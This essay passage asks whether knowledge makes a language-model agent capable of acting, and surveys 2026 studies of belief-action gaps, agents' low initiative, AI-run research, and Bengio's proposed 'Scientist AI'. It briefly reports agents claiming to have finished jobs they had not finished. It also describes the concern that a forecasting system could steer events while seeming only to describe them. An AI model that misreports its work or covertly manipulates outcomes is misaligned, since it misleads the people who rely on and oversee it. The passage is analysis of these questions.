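Neither experiment covered models that reason at length before answering, though such models now do much of the work of AI agents. Schmied and colleagues tested only Gemma 2, and Everitt and colleagues excluded reasoning models because they often made up the results of their own actions.

*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) included OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent reasoning model, in a larger test. The researchers collected 19,663 situations from simulated households, customer service, web browsing and similar settings. In each situation, they asked a model factual questions, such as whether its last action had worked, and separately asked it to choose the next action from a list. The table compares GPT-6.1 Sol with Kev-9B, a small model that chooses without writing out any reasoning.

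| Result | GPT-6.1 Sol | Kev-9B |
|---|---|---|
| All facts right, action right | 84.4% | 41.6% |
| All facts right, action wrong | 9.9% | 18.4% |
| Some fact wrong, action right | 4.0% | 21.0% |
| Some fact wrong, action wrong | 1.7% | 19.0% |

When GPT-6.1 Sol chose the wrong action, it had all the facts right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for Kev-9B. The share was higher for GPT-6.1 Sol because it made far fewer mistakes in which it also had a fact wrong. Mistakes made with all the facts right were themselves about half as common as in Kev-9B, so the higher share doesn't mean that better models act on their knowledge less.

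A defender of the epistemic measure claim could say that the models lacked some fact that the researchers didn't ask about. Li and colleagues accept that their questions may have missed something, so they also built situations in which the answers were enough to determine the right action. Some models could read every fact from the record of events and choose perfectly when they saw only a list of the facts. When they had to do both at once, their accuracy fell by 20 to 45 percentage points.

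The defender's better reply is that working out what to do from the facts is also a kind of knowledge. A model that knows the door is locked and the key is in the drawer, but doesn't conclude that it should open the drawer, lacks knowledge of this kind. This reply fits many of these mistakes, but not Gemma 2's, because Gemma 2 had concluded which button was best before it pressed another.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, move through a maze where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. In three of the failures they examined, it walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. They also trained simple programs to read from the model's internal activity where it was and whether it held the key. After the model had reasoned, its moves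 fitted this information better, but the programs read the information less accurately. For example, their accuracy on whether it held the key fell from 100 per cent before reasoning to 89.5 per cent afterwards.

This result may not show agency improving while knowledge declines, even though it appears to. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an earlier, similar study, suggests that a model's internal activity shifts during reasoning from the layout of its surroundings to its next move. That shift would explain why the key is harder to detect without the model having lost the information. Okcu and colleagues also had to infer the model's preferences from its moves. After the model had reasoned, those preferences predicted only 45 per cent of its moves in new positions, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

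Models can also be good at long tasks without taking much initiative. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents their own computers, email accounts and saved notes, and a way to resume work on their own. Two of the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the twelve-hour horizon. The agents rarely used this freedom to pursue a project independently, and usually asked people for detailed instructions. One did so even after its owner told it to act autonomously.

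Bugs in the scheduling software may explain some of this, although the researchers didn't see more initiative after they fixed their setup. The agents also couldn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them, and some reported finishing jobs that they hadn't finished. A defender can count these failures of self-knowledge as epistemic. Waiting for instructions is harder to explain as a lack of knowledge, and may simply be what the developers trained the models to do.

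### Good engineering and poor research

In the tests described so far, someone already knew what a successful result would be. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a harder task. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data a model receives no longer resemble its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and access to powerful computers and the internet. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would grade submissions to a leading conference.

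The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and their early ideas resembled those of the original researchers. But the authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests that couldn't have shown much about whether the ideas worked.

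The agents also had good advice about what was wrong. They could send drafts to a separate copy of the model that acted as a referee, and it never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It identified many of the flaws that the authors later complained about, such as hand-picked examples. In response, the agents added caveats and made smaller claims but did not rethink the research.

The reviews listed the fatal flaws alongside many trivial ones, and the agents treated them all as similar, so this isn't clearly a case of knowledge without agency. Someone who can recite every objection to her plan without seeing which one is fatal to it doesn't fully understand the objections. Under English law, the test would be whether she could "use or weigh" the information, and that ability is only partly a matter of knowledge. It is harder to explain by ignorance why both agents left more than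 half their budget for running the model unspent, since they could see the balance and the researchers had encouraged them to use it. Even here, Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the agents didn't grasp what the limits meant.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same ways. The AI referee's agreement with the authors is weaker support than it seems, because a referee that rejected everything would also have agreed with them.

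METR has since found a similar weakness. Its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) used longer and more open-ended tasks than before. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

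None of this stops AI from speeding up research when people supply the judgement. Earlier the same month, METR reported that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers were still in control of the process, as The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

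### An AI that explains without acting

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would understand a great deal without pursuing goals. It would form theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities. It could help with research, judge whether another AI's plan was dangerous, and help people build smarter systems without relying on agents that might escape their control.

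If such a system is possible, knowledge is not sufficient for agency. A Scientist AI and an agent could understand chemistry, people and themselves equally well. Both would give the same answer if asked how to make a vaccine, but only the agent might go on to order the ingredients, hire a laboratory and try again if the first batch spoiled.

Bengio and his colleagues worry that agency could emerge unintentionally. Suppose a system that learns from whether its forecasts come true predicts a run on a bank. If people read the forecast and rush to withdraw their money, the forecast comes true, and the system has in effect learned that alarming forecasts succeed. It might then steer events while appearing only to describe them. To prevent this, they suggest using fixed training data that doesn't depend on the effects of the system's answers, and limiting the system to counterfactual questions,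 such as what would happen to the bank if nobody saw the forecast.

These measures deal with the effects of the system's answers on the world, but investigation is also a kind of activity. A good scientist decides which experiment to run next and gives up on hopeless ideas. A system that did this well would have to choose means to an end, even if the end was only a better theory. The designers could have people choose the experiments, but the system might then learn more slowly than an agent would. If acting is one of the main ways of learning, as Chai and Railton claim, this could be a serious handicap.

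It would also be easy to turn a Scientist AI into part of an agent. Someone could repeatedly ask it which action would most likely make him rich, and have a program carry out each answer. Together, the AI and the program would then pursue his goal. This is a good reason to doubt that a Scientist AI would be safe no matter who uses it, but it doesn't show that the AI had goals before he added the program.

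By Dennett's test, even a well-behaved Scientist AI might have a minimal goal, since we could predict its answers by assuming that it aims at the truth. But if it has less agency than another system with the same knowledge, then that knowledge isn't sufficient for the other system's degree of agency. The Scientist AI is a better example than the chatbot and the coding agent that run on the same model, because it could have every tool that an agent has and still have no project of its own.

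### Why rising scores don't establish a measure

The strong correlation between GPQA scores and time horizons still suggests that knowledge has something to do with competence at long tasks. For example, a programmer who doesn't know what a database is would make little progress on a four-hour database task. The world-model theorem also gives a reason to expect a connection.

But release dates fit the table just as well. Every later model has a longer horizon, though being newer doesn't make a model more of an agent. Developers have given successive models more computing power and more practice at completing tasks, which could raise both the GPQA score and the horizon without either causing the other. The relation between the two also varies. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the GPQA score rose by 8 points and the horizon became eight times as long, while from GPT-4 to o1, the score rose by 40 points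 and the horizon became only ten times as long. GPQA also has too few hard questions to distinguish, near the top of its scale, a model that knows a little more from one that knows far more.

Time horizons are a disputed measure of agency. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's and Google's data on real work inside the companies show much shorter horizons than METR's tests suggest, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, the correlation is between knowledge and success at well-defined tasks that a computer can mark, which is only part of agency.

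A model with more knowledge sometimes acts worse than another from the same period. In tests by Li and colleagues, Torchcast-27B got every fact right in 86 per cent of situations and Clef-27B in 83 per cent, but Torchcast chose the right action only 68 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for Clef.

Experiments on a single model are more informative than these comparisons because researchers can change one thing and keep the rest the same. Everitt and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers when told to "really go for it" and shorter ones when told that its answer didn't matter, though neither message contained any information about the blocks.

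Li and colleagues did the reverse by giving models the correct answers to the factual questions before asking them to act. This raised accuracy by at most 7 percentage points for all but two of the systems. In the simulated households, giving one model its next sub-goal, such as finding a mug before trying to heat it, raised its accuracy by 16 points, whereas no set of facts raised it by more than 5. If a defender counts a sub-goal as knowledge of what to do next, then the epistemic capacity that predicts good conduct includes the ability to plan, and a model could answer every GPQA question correctly without having much of that ability.
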